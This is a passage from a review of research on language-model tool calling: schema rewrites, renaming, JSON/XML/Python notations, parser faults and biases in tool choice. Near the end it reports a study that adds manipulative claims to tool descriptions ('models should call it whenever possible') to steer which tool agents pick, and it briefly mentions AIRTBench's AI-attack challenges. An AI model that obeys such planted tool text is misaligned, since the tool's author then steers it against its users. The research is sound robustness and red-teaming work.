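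Splitting tools did little harm, even when it produced more than ten times as many tools. Liu and colleagues report that merging all the tools in an area into one lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models, though their model-by-model table gives 17. Success with a merged tool depends a lot on how it takes its arguments, and they tried three arrangements. In the flat version, the model names an operation and fills in arguments with prefixed names such as `set_thermostat::zone`. In the nested version, it names an operation and puts the arguments in one shared object. In the union version, each operation has its own object, and the model selects an operation by filling in that object.

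| Model | Original success | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

Every model scored at least 19 points lower on the nested version, including the Qwen3.5 models, which handled most other changes well. This is probably because the shared object pools the arguments of every operation. In the paper's example, the schema doesn't show which arguments belong to `set_thermostat` and which belong to other operations. The available actions are the same, but the model has less information about how to call them.

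Success also depends on which tools are grouped together. In one experiment, the researchers merged all 168 tools into twelve with uninformative names, `group_01` to `group_12`. Llama-3.1-8B completed 60% of tasks when each group contained the tools from one area, but only 14% when the groups were random. Giving the groups organized by area meaningful names added one percentage point.

Most changes to how a single tool was presented barely affected success. Nesting arguments, removing descriptions and reordering arguments each changed every open model's success rate by at most four points. Replacing tool names with meaningless ones like `fn_1748c5` changed the rate by at most three points for eight of the nine models, but cut Qwen2.5-7B's from 54% to 27%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the loss shrank to three points at 14 billion parameters and disappeared at 32 billion. Most models could evidently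 choose a tool if either its name or its description was informative.

Multi-call protocols reduced success the most. With schema discovery, six of the seven models that the researchers class as earlier-generation completed 3% to 29% of tasks, although they followed the protocol well when asked for one isolated action. The two Qwen3.5 models scored between 75% and 84% on tasks with multi-call protocols.

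The transaction protocol may lower scores partly because it requires more calls. An average task needs 2.8 actions with 2.4 arguments each, so the protocol turns about three calls into twelve or thirteen. If each extra call had a 10% chance of error, Qwen3-4B's score would fall from 77% to roughly 28%, which matches its actual score. But longer protocols don't always lower scores. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% with the transaction protocol, slightly above its score with the original schema. Reference resolution also adds calls, and models that handled it did at least as well as before.

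Each closed model's success varied by 32 points across the schemas. The models struggled most when they saw the tools of all twelve areas at once, either merged into one tool per area or listed separately with the area's name as a prefix. Multi-call protocols caused them less trouble. Results for Qwen3-4B suggest that the longer list made choosing a tool harder and that the prefixes were harmless. It scored 77% when it saw only the relevant area, 71% with the full list under the original names, and 70% with the full list and prefixes.

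### Four existing benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks: BFCL, τ²-bench (customer service for an airline and a shop), AutomationBench and MCP-Atlas. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-4B. This time, a call that didn't fit the new schema was dropped, with no error message or second attempt.

Full merging again caused some of the largest drops in success. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 73% to 6% on BFCL and by 44 points on AutomationBench, compared with one point on the invented tasks. The lack of a second attempt could explain this difference, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

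Changes to a single tool's appearance usually lowered scores less, but there were exceptions. Removing descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's BFCL score by 23 points, and prefixing names lowered Qwen3-4B's by 23 points, from a starting score of 33. The researchers didn't try opaque names on these benchmarks, so their finding that such names are nearly harmless comes only from the invented tasks. The airline set has only 50 tasks and doesn't distinguish the schemas well. For example, full merging appeared to raise Qwen3-4B's score there by 14 points.

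Models can also pick up old names from the conversation. When the history showed earlier calls under their original names, the model copied those names in its next turn. The researchers rewrote the history to match the new schema so that they wouldn't mistake this copying for a habit from training.

### Seven kinds of failure

A program sorted the failed attempts on the invented tasks into seven kinds. It checked for each kind in the order below and assigned the first one that applied.

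| Failure | What happens | Silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Livelock | The model retries or asks questions until it runs out of turns | No |
| Broken transaction | It skips a step, or writes to a transaction it never opened | No |
| Rejected and stuck | It writes a call the schema doesn't allow and can't recover | No |
| Wrong class | It sends an operation to the wrong group of tools | No |
| Under-execution | It leaves out a required action | Yes |
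| Over-execution | It takes an extra action or repeats one | Yes |
| Wrong arguments | It takes the right actions with at least one wrong value | Yes |

The schema strongly influences how a model fails. With fully merged tools, models mostly had their calls rejected and got stuck, while with transactions, they produced broken transactions. With schema discovery, they mainly passed wrong arguments, so a developer who monitored only error messages would miss many of the failures.

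Some failures depended on the model rather than the schema. Qwen2.5-7B tended to take extra actions under almost every schema, and Gemma-4-12B went into livelock with merged tools.

These labels are better for comparing schemas than for diagnosing single attempts. In an audit, three language models labelled 150 failed attempts without access to the program's labels, and at least two of them agreed on 88% of the attempts. The models couldn't identify two of the seven kinds of failure because their records lacked the necessary error flags. For the other five kinds, the majority label matched the program's in 77% of cases.

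### The right action in the wrong form

A model can choose the right action but have its call rejected because the schema doesn't allow the form it used. For example, if a developer has merged the heating tools into `execute`, a model might still call `set_thermostat` directly, with the right zone, mode and temperature.

To count these cases, Liu and colleagues reran the tests and had the adapter carry out such calls instead of rejecting them. The resulting change in success, called the schema-form gap, is the loss caused by the form of the calls. With fully merged tools, it made up 69 of the 70 points that Qwen3-30B-A3B lost from merging and 38 of the 41 that Qwen3-4B lost.

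Results from constrained decoding support this reading. Forcing the first call to fit the merged schema raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate from 7% to 74%, close to its original 77%.

Accepting malformed calls can also lower success, because an error message gives a model a chance to revise its call. With one merged tool per area, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points better when the program rejected malformed calls than when it executed them. For the two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B, accepting malformed calls never added more than two points, so Gemma's failure with merged tools must have a cause other than malformed calls.

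### Scrambled names in RoTBench

An older benchmark, *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found renaming much more harmful. It uses 105 requests and 568 tools, with four levels of changes. The Slight level misspells names, and the Medium level reverses them or replaces them with random characters. The Heavy level swaps names between tools in half the cases. In the rest, it gives some tools a new required parameter or shuffles their parameter names. The Union level combines a change to tool names with a change to parameters.

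In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) reran the test on four small models as part of their work on PA-Tool, a method that replaces tool names with ones familiar to the model. The table compares how often three of these models and GPT-4 (2024 results) chose the right tool on their first call.

| Model | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
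| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 47.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 60.0 | 58.1 |

The fourth small model, Qwen2.5-3B, chose correctly in only 12.4% of cases even with clean names, so it had little to lose.

Meaningless names hurt these three small models more than swapped names did, but swapped names hurt GPT-4 more. Lee and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from any plausible-looking name, even one attached to the wrong tool. GPT-4 seems to have used the descriptions when names were meaningless, but relied on the names when they looked informative. The comparison is rough because half the cases at the Slight, Medium and Heavy levels change parameters rather than tool names.

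The schemas in RoTBench are also not all equivalent. A new required parameter changes what the model has to supply, so some of the drop in success at the Heavy level comes from extra work. Humans' average score for choosing tools fell by less than three points across the levels, which suggests that the altered schemas still contained enough information.

### Misleading names and failed calls

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by applying 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 single-turn tasks. The test was based on faults that developers had reported in real agent software or that earlier studies had documented.

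- Typing errors in the request, or rewording of the request or the tool descriptions, cost less than 5 points on average for every model.
- Adding a similar tool or a second tool with the same name usually cost 10 to 20 points.
- Misleading information about tools cost roughly 40 points.
- An error in response to the model's first call, such as a timeout, cost roughly 30 points.

In the misleading cases, a rival tool may have a suffix such as `_Fast` or `_Budget`, while the right tool has a misleading description or a note about its response time. Zhou and colleagues report that models often chose the rival for its attractive name, even when its description listed a higher cost. Success fell most when the right tool also had an abbreviated name. But these tests often change the name and the description together, so the 40 points don't measure the effect of names alone.

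Larger models were not reliably better at handling misleading information, which lowered LoopTool-8B's score by 43 points and LoopTool-32B's by 51. Within the Qwen3 family, the drop was 41 points at 8 billion parameters, 46 at 14 billion and 37 at 32 billion. The margins of error are about seven points either way, so these figures don't establish a trend with size. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped 33 points.

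### Scores for each stage of a call

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) traces failures to the stage where they began. Its scorer works backwards through the stages of choosing a tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments and interpreting the result. A call may have the wrong arguments, for example, because the model chose the wrong tool and then filled in that tool's arguments.

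The seven models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and averaged 97.9% without disturbances. The benchmark then disturbed one part of the process at a time:

| What changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| The tools' names, descriptions or similarity to each other | 91.8% |
| The wording of the request | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool, such as a timeout | 68.8% |
| The content of the tool's output | 45.5% |

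When only the names changed, some to readable aliases and others to what looked like internal codes, the success rate was 93.0%. In 89% of the failures caused by interface changes, the model chose the wrong tool. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 21 of 30 tasks with altered interfaces. It succeeded on all 30 when the researchers added explicit aliases beside the altered names, so the missing names had caused the failures.

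The low score for altered output partly reflects failures the models could not have avoided. Models succeeded only 14.2% of the time on the hardest kind of alteration, which removed evidence from what the tool returned. A human judge examined 60 of these cases and found the answer at least partly recoverable in 41, but in only 7 of the 20 with the heaviest damage.

### Rephrased requests and extra tools

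Grading can also lower scores. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, rephrased 200 BFCL requests without changing their meaning. Scores fell by 8% to 19% of their original value, excluding one model whose published scores and percentages disagree. But 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values, and the researchers attribute most of the failures to the grading.

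One reworded request had "Miami,FL" in place of "Miami,Florida". Models wrote "Miami, FL" in the call, and BFCL's matcher rejected it because its list of accepted values didn't include that spelling. Agarwal and colleagues found similar unfair rejections in other datasets. The small losses from rewording on AgentRobustBench also suggest that models handle paraphrases better than the BFCL figures imply.

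Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also added about three related tools to each task, which lowered scores by 1% to 8%. The models made real mistakes here. For example, when a user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model requested the whole league table instead of using the tool that looks up a single team.

### When renaming hurts

The results on renaming look contradictory. In tests by Liu and colleagues, opaque names made almost no difference to most models, but RoTBench's Medium level nearly halved the scores of some small models. Two models appear in both sets of tests, which helps to separate the possible explanations.

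Qwen2.5-7B did badly in both, falling from 54% to 27% with opaque names and from 49.5% to 28.1% at the Medium level. The loss from opaque names disappeared in larger Qwen2.5 models, so model size explains some of the disagreement. The recent models in ToolRobustBench lost only about five points from new names, which fits this pattern.

Llama-3.1-8B lost at most three points with opaque names but 26 at RoTBench's Medium level, so model size can't explain the difference. One difference between the tests that could matter is that RoTBench scores the first call, whereas Liu and colleagues let a model correct rejected calls. Lee and colleagues found that small models often invent plausible tool names that don't exist, and an error message can help them correct this mistake. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) accordingly proposes handling interface changes after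 deployment with repairs while a model is in use, instead of further training.

The other difference is that RoTBench scrambles only half the tool names at a time. The model may then have to choose between a correct tool with a meaningless name and wrong tools with sensible-looking names. When every name is meaningless, the model has to rely on the descriptions. Neither study varied retries and partial renaming separately, so it isn't clear which mattered more for Llama.

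A misleading tool name, unlike a meaningless one, gives the model false information. GPT-4's results suggest that a model can ignore a meaningless name but still be misled by a familiar word on the wrong tool. If the model makes a valid call to that tool, it won't get an error message to alert it to the mistake.

The effect of renaming a tool also depends on the model's earlier training. None of the models that Liu and colleagues tested had trained on the thermostat tool, so they hadn't learned its old name. But the AgentLM model whose WebShop performance collapsed after renaming had trained on recordings full of the old names. A small loss from renaming unfamiliar tools is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer renames the tools a model was trained on.

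### Overfitting or a harder interface

Schema bias is not in itself evidence of overfitting, because some of the drops in success could also occur in a model that had not overfit to any format. Random groups of tools make the right one harder to find, a pooled set of arguments leaves out useful information, and a longer protocol creates more chances for error. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced one lookup with a chain of three, and Qwen3-4B's success fell by 86 points.

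The differences between models are better evidence of learned preferences. Gemma-4-12B fails completely with the flat merged tool but loses only three points with the union version, while Qwen3-4B does much worse with the union version than with the flat one. If one format were simply harder, both models should do worse with it. Their training data may have favoured different formats, but the models also differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't test the cause.

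The schema-form gap also suggests that Qwen3-30B-A3B has a general habit, learned from many interfaces rather than one, of treating operation names as tool names. It usually chose the right operation but called it as if it were a tool. It can't have memorised the thermostat's original schema, since Liu and colleagues invented it for their test, but it could have read the name `set_thermostat` in the flat merged tool's list of operations. The Qwen3.5 models almost never made this mistake.

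In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and two further-trained versions of it, one fine-tuned on recorded tool calls and one trained with the reinforcement-learning method of Qian and colleagues. Misleading tool information lowered their scores by 44.6, 44.3 and 45.0 points respectively. The original model already had this weakness, and neither training method changed it much.

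When the first call failed, the original model recovered in 37% of cases, the reinforcement-trained version in 32%, and the fine-tuned version in only 2%. Without errors, the fine-tuned version did almost as well as the original.

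## Does it matter whether calls are written in JSON, XML or code?

Changing only the notation in which a model reads and writes tool calls can leave its score unchanged or lower it by more than a third. Most recent commercial models do at least as well writing calls in Python as in JSON, but open models often do much worse with notations they have rarely seen.

A drop like this may occur because the model has a habit of writing one notation, because it struggles to follow any strict format while working on the task, or because the parser or chat template is faulty. The score looks the same in each case, but only the habit is a form of overfitting.

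### One call in three notations

In JSON, the call for Saturday's forecast in Oslo is:

```
{"name": "forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "date": "2026-12-12"}}
```

*SCAD* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, uses an XML-style notation. The same call becomes:

```
<function=forecast>
<parameter=city>Oslo</parameter>
<parameter=date>2026-12-12</parameter>
</function>
```

In Python, it is:

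```
forecast(city="Oslo", date="2026-12-12")
```

The tool and the two values are the same each time, but the notations make different demands. The XML-style call has no quotation marks, so the parser needs the schema to tell whether a value such as 21 is a number or text. On the other hand, the model can write a long value over several lines just as it is, whereas in JSON it has to write each line break as `\n`. Python is more than a notation, because a model can also loop over calls:

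```
for day in ["2026-12-12", "2026-12-13"]:
    print(forecast(city="Oslo", date=day))
```

Before training, developers run each recorded conversation through a chat template, which determines the notation for tool calls. The template in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), for a speech model that calls tools, puts the schemas in a marked block of the system message and then gives the required format for calls and results. If developers use only one template, every call in the training data has the same tags, punctuation and order of parts, and the model learns these along with the tool's name and arguments.

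The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used other developers' models to generate much of the training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), its family of open models. The team's data checker rejects any example that still contains those models' tool-call markup, such as DeepSeek's or Kimi's.

### Replacing JSON with compact notations

JSON uses many tokens for braces, quotation marks and repeated labels. *Notation Matters* tests two replacements that use fewer. TOON lays data out with indentation and tables, and TRON declares a repeated structure once and then lists only the values. The study keeps the tasks the same while changing the notation, but it doesn't cover XML or program code.

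The researchers ran four open models on BFCL and three other benchmarks. They tested one model, Qwen3-32B, with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. Providers' function-calling services accept only JSON calls, so the researchers put the schemas into the prompt as text and parsed the calls themselves. In one condition, the models read schemas and results in the new notation but wrote their calls in JSON. In the other, they wrote their calls in the new notation too.

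The table shows BFCL scores for three of the five configurations.

| Model | JSON only | Reads TOON, writes JSON | Reads and writes TOON | Reads TRON, writes JSON | Reads and writes TRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 82.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93.0 | 90.2 | 57.7 | 66.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 85.5 | 81.5 | 55.9 | 76.9 | 55.0 |

Qwen3 and Llama read TOON almost as well as JSON, but they lost another 32 and 26 points, respectively, when they also had to write it. Mistral had trouble reading TOON, but its score rose slightly when it also had to write it.

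The worst failures came in tasks that need several calls at once. When models wrote these calls in TOON or TRON, most combinations of model and notation scored close to zero, although the prompt showed how to lay out a list of calls. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned to write parallel calls almost entirely in JSON. They didn't train a model on TOON or TRON calls to check this, so lists of calls may just be harder to write in those notations.

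The pilot runs give better evidence of a habit. The prompt for one benchmark originally divided each turn into lines labelled "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input", and asked for TOON or TRON after the last label, but the models tended to write JSON there. The researchers then dropped the labels and had the models write each turn as a single TOON or TRON document. The labels don't make TOON harder to write, so if they caused the JSON, the likely reason is that the models had often seen JSON after such labels. However, the researchers give no figures for these runs.

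A model can do better with a less familiar notation than with JSON. On MCPToolBench++, a benchmark with long tool lists, Mistral scored 8.3 with JSON and 25.3 when it read and wrote TRON. The researchers hypothesize that removing repeated punctuation makes it easier for a small model to find the relevant information.

Compact notation can also increase total token use, because when a call doesn't parse, the agent has to reason again and write a new call. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with many steps, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode used 41% more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and its success rate fell from 5.7% to 1.1%.

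BFCL v4 includes a format-sensitivity test, which EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists alongside web search and memory as a building block for agents. *Notation Matters* changes the notation of BFCL's ordinary tasks instead of using that test. A larger comparison of JSON with Python also changes the notation of the ordinary tasks.

### JSON calls or a Python script

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 309 BFCL v4 tasks to 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the JSON condition, the models used the providers' ordinary function calling. In the Python condition, they received each tool as a Python function and wrote a script that called the functions they needed. The functions only returned their arguments, which a program then compared with the reference calls.

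The averages were close, at 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for Python, but they hide a split. Three models did far worse in Python:

| Model | JSON | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Average of the other 11 models | 78.0% | 82.3% |

All three models wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so any script of more than one line failed with a syntax error. The prompt had told them not to do this, and other models followed the same prompt without trouble.

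Patel and colleagues don't determine the cause, but their set-up may have contributed. The models passed the script as an argument to another tool, `execute`, which ran it as a shell command, so they had to write Python inside a command inside an ordinary tool call. In JSON, `\n` is the correct way to write a line break, and a model that escapes it once too often produces this error. The low scores therefore show that these models had trouble nesting one notation inside another, but are weak evidence of whether they could write a plain Python call.

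Patel and colleagues also conclude that success with Python depends on a model's generation. The three GPT-5.6 models fit this conclusion, and two of them gained 10.6 points with Python, which is more than the margins of error can explain. But GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, failed with Python, while the older GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did not. For most of the other models, the difference between JSON and Python was within the margin of error of four or five points.

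Python's clearest advantage was in tasks that need dozens of separate calls. In JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every required call when a task needed up to 70, but its success rate fell to 75% at 72 calls and zero at 100. In Python, it succeeded every time at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6-Sol managed all 100 calls in JSON, so JSON itself doesn't impose the limit. Python's advantage here comes from loops rather than syntax, since a loop spares the model from writing a hundred nearly identical calls.

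The researchers also tested chains of calls, in which one tool's result becomes the next tool's input. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8% with JSON and 96.2% with Python on 52 such tasks. But the Python functions returned only their arguments, so the model had to work out the intermediate results itself. In one example, it called a tool for finding a circle's circumference, but calculated the circumference in its own script and passed that number to the next tool. The higher score means that the model got the arguments right more often, not that it used what the first tool returned.

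### The effort of following a format

A model may do worse in a strict format because following the format interferes with solving the problem. If so, switching from JSON to another equally strict notation shouldn't help much.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested this on reasoning problems instead of tool use. Four models answered 100 hard competition math problems, either in free text or in a detailed JSON or XML structure with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. The models were also asked to give the same details in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of longer instructions. The table gives the accuracy of the three models with results in every condition.

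| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

JSON and XML reduced the two weaker models' performance by similar amounts, which a habit of writing JSON can't explain. On easy school mathematics, no format significantly changed any model's performance.

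Fan concludes that structured output lowers accuracy when a model has little spare capacity. Haiku does not fit this view well, because it matched Sonnet in free text but lost 36 points in JSON. Most of that loss came from hitting the output limit, so a higher limit would have removed much of it. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence, because its accuracy still fell by 28 points when it had four times the output limit and finished every answer.

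Letting the models reason freely before converting their solutions to JSON recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. A similar remedy exists for tool calls. The protocol in *SCAD*, for example, lets a model reason in ordinary language before a call, but not after it.

Some ways of calling tools keep the model from writing out its working before it answers. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, the model wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model used it for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. A forced call is a poor way to collect the answer to a hard problem, whatever notation it uses.

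An ordinary tool call is much less demanding than Fan's structure. The Oslo call has two short values, and the hard part of such a call is usually choosing the tool. Effort matters more when an argument contains the work itself, such as a long program or a report.

When Qwen3-32B read tool schemas in TOON but wrote its calls in JSON, it scored 90.2 on BFCL with thinking and 63.1 without, so reasoning first helped it cope with an unfamiliar schema. When it also had to write its calls in TOON, it averaged 25% over the four benchmarks with or without thinking. If the only difficulty were doing two things at once, thinking first should have helped here too. A habit of writing JSON calls, or too little practice writing TOON, fits this result better.

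### Faults in templates and parsers

A faulty template can hide information that the model needs. The K2 Team wanted to show its models tools in shorter notations than JSON, so it wrote code to convert the schemas. Early versions lost some of the content. In one airline tool, the passenger argument referred to a definition elsewhere in the schema, and the converted text left out that definition's fields. The model had to guess the field names. It sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, and the tool rejected the call.

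In the logs, this looks like a model inventing argument names. But when the team repaired the conversion, accuracy on BFCL's single-turn tasks rose from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of schema and call notation. Many of the differences between JSON and Python in the comparison by Patel and colleagues are no larger than this 2.3-point gain, so a small effect is weak evidence that notation matters until someone has checked the template.

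Parser faults can have a far larger effect. During the pilot runs for *Notation Matters*, Qwen3 in thinking mode and a DeepSeek model put their reasoning before each call, and the parser treated that reasoning as malformed output. The parser also failed when Llama-4-Scout wrapped its calls in code-block markers. According to the paper, such faults would have silently reduced whole sets of results to zero if they had not been repaired.

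A score of zero can also reflect a real failure by the model. Llama-4-Scout still scored zero on MCPToolBench++ after the repairs because it didn't follow the instructions for laying out its response. It scored zero in every notation, including JSON, so the result isn't evidence against TOON or TRON.

A score of zero is harder to interpret when the test uses only one protocol. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 70 challenges in breaking the security of AI systems. The models had to write Python and run it through a tool. Llama 3.3 70B solved none, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43. A model can fail such a test because it can't find the weakness or because it can't call the tool properly. The paper usefully records invalid responses, which break the expected format or fail to call the tool, separately from errors in the code that ran.

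Later training results suggest that a model can quickly learn to avoid invalid calls. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train a version of its largest model for office work, penalizing malformed calls and calls to tools that don't exist. The share of attempts containing at least one such call fell from 32.2% to 0.10%, and almost all of the improvement came in the first 30 training steps.

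### One template or nine configurations

Developers who want to keep a model from relying on one notation can train it on several, as the K2 Team did. The team presented tools in JSON, XML or Markdown (a light notation for formatted text) and had the model write calls in JSON, XML or a typed version of XML, which makes nine configurations. XML and Markdown each accounted for 40% of the tool presentations, and XML accounted for half of the calls.

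The team reasoned that a model shown the same kind of tool in many notations should learn what the tool does instead of one syntax. For everyday use, the team then chose to present tools in Markdown, which took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on its data.

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in stages on mathematics, web search, customer service for a shop, and following instructions. The source datasets had calls in code, various kinds of JSON or special tags. The researchers converted all of them to a single template, the one used by the Qwen3 models, in which schemas and calls are JSON and tags mark each call and result.

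They give two reasons. A model that has to learn several notations for the same operation gets less practice in each, which could make it harder to transfer skills between tasks. A single notation also needs only one parser, so there are fewer places for faults like those in the K2 Team's templates.

Neither group tested its choice by training a second model with the other policy and everything else the same (an ablation). The K2 Team explains its nine configurations without comparing its model to one that learned only one configuration, and Wang and colleagues used the Qwen3 template throughout.

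Their other results show that neither policy is enough by itself. The largest K2-Horizon model still had trouble with the formats of unfamiliar harnesses after training on nine configurations and then on several kinds of task, so the team added another round of fine-tuning. In *ACLArena*, the model's score on a search benchmark fell from 45.2 to 14.6 after it trained on customer service, even though both tasks used the same call notation. The loss might have been greater without the shared notation.

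The two policies also suit different purposes. Wang and colleagues controlled both the training and the program that ran their model, so the model never needed a second notation. The K2 Team released its models for other people to use in their own harnesses, where a habit of writing one notation would do more harm. Researchers could measure what variety adds by training one copy of a model on a single notation and another on several, using the same tasks, and then testing both on a notation that neither has seen.

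## Why do valid calls go to the wrong tool or carry the wrong values?

A model can write a valid call to the wrong tool because the request supplies a value for every parameter, the tool's description makes it sound good, or the tool comes first in the list. It can also pick the right tool but fill in a wrong value because of an unrelated fact it has stored about the user. These calls fit the schema, so the errors can easily go unnoticed.

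### Values that fit an irrelevant tool

Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only available tool checks sales for the Nintendo Switch. The model should say that it has no suitable tool. But the tool takes a game title and a region, and the request contains both. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models often call such a tool anyway, a tendency they named structural alignment bias.

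Earlier tests of refusal mostly paired each request with a random tool, which rarely takes the same arguments as the right one. The researchers built their own test, SABEval, by turning tools from two benchmarks into 101 templates and deriving sibling tools from each. Siblings take the same parameters but do different jobs, like the PlayStation and Switch tools. Each of the 5,050 items pairs a request written for one tool with one of its siblings, so any call the model makes is a mistake.

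Five open models called random tools at most 0.16% of the time. On SABEval, Watt-Tool-8B made a wrong call on 10.5% of items, and the other four models did so on 34% to 42%. When each tool had four more parameters and each request supplied values for them, the highest wrong-call rate was 90.4%.

This comparison can't show that the fit of the arguments causes the wrong calls, because a Switch tool is also closer in subject to a PlayStation request than a random tool is. The researchers therefore edited the parameters while keeping the request and the tool's function the same. The table illustrates the edits with the Switch tool and gives Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls over the whole set.

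| Edit | Parameters | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | `game_title`, `region` | 53.4% |
| Add one | `game_title`, `region`, `include_dlc` | 46.2% |
| Remove one | `game_title` | 26.1% |
| Substitute one | `game_title`, `include_dlc` | 23.2% |

Substitution has the largest effect. It removes the parameter for the user's region and adds one that the request doesn't mention. The paper reports that the rate of wrong calls fell by a relative 58% for Qwen3-8B (the rates above give 57%) and 83% for Watt-Tool. Since the tool's subject stays the same, this is good evidence that models make wrong calls because the request's values fit the tool's parameters. But Qwen3-8B still made far more wrong calls after substitution than with random tools, perhaps because the subject was related and one parameter still matched.

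Similar wording doesn't explain the bias. In another experiment, the researchers moved values from a tool's parameters into its description, so that a tool recommending sandals by gender became one recommending men's sandals. Qwen3-8B's wrong calls fell from 78% with one value moved to 57% with four, even though moving four made the tool's text more similar to the request.

To find a mechanism, the researchers looked at attention weights, which control how much information passes between parts of the text inside a model. They estimated how much each weight pushed the model towards a call or a refusal, then compared the original items with versions that had mismatched parameters or the correct tool. They found two competing pathways. One compares the tool's purpose with the request and pushes the model towards refusal, while the other matches values to parameters and pushes it towards a call.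 When models made wrong calls, the first pathway was weaker and the second stronger than when they refused.

The proposed fix strengthens the first pathway and weakens the second while the model runs, without retraining it. The next table shows its effect on Qwen3-8B with tools that the researchers had not used to find the pathways. Each tool had one extra parameter.

| Remedy | Wrong calls |
|---|---|
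| None | 51.6% |
| Instruction to point out when no tool fits | 34.3% |
| Adjusted attention | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 2.5% |
| One full example of a correct refusal in the prompt | 84.1% |

The worked example made the results much worse, possibly because it showed the model another request whose values fitted a tool. On ACEBench, a general tool-use benchmark, adjusting attention lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 71 to 67 on tasks with a single call but raised it from 62 to 66 on tasks with parallel calls. Letting the model reason first also helped, but it still made wrong calls 31% of the time on a smaller sample, down from 47%.

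### Choosing among tools that can all do the job

When several tools can do the same job, it is reasonable to choose between them by their parameters. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five recent models sets of equivalent tools that differed in only one field: the server name, tool name, description or parameters. Such choices are common in practice. The public tools they examined included 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them.

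Parameters had the largest effect. When one of two email tools called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, models chose that tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was called `receiver`, they chose the tool in 35% to 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal code, whereas the request contains an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same field descriptions, so the models were probably using the name to guess what the tool would accept.

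To separate these effects from a preference for certain positions in the list, the researchers modelled the probability of choosing tool i as

P(i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j)

Here x_i is 1 if the tool has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of that difference, and γ_i is the effect of position i. Changing the version multiplies the odds of choosing a tool by exp(β). Among the statistically clear results with three tools, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4.4.

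Position mattered most when the tools differed little in other ways. When two tools for placing an order differed only in server or tool name, all five models chose the first one in at least 92% of trials.

A clear requirement could override the effect of tool order. When a user asked to copy in another person and only one tool had a `cc` field, every model always chose that tool, even when it was listed second. But when the same tool also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, three models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the other trials, the parameter name, normally a sensible clue, led them to choose a tool that couldn't send the copy.

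A tool's description can also affect which of two otherwise identical tools a model calls. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) duplicated the tool in each of 258 BFCL items and edited one copy's description. They tested the two copies in both orders and counted how often a model called each one correctly. The table shows the edited copy's count divided by the original's.

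| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective tool and models should call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| It is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
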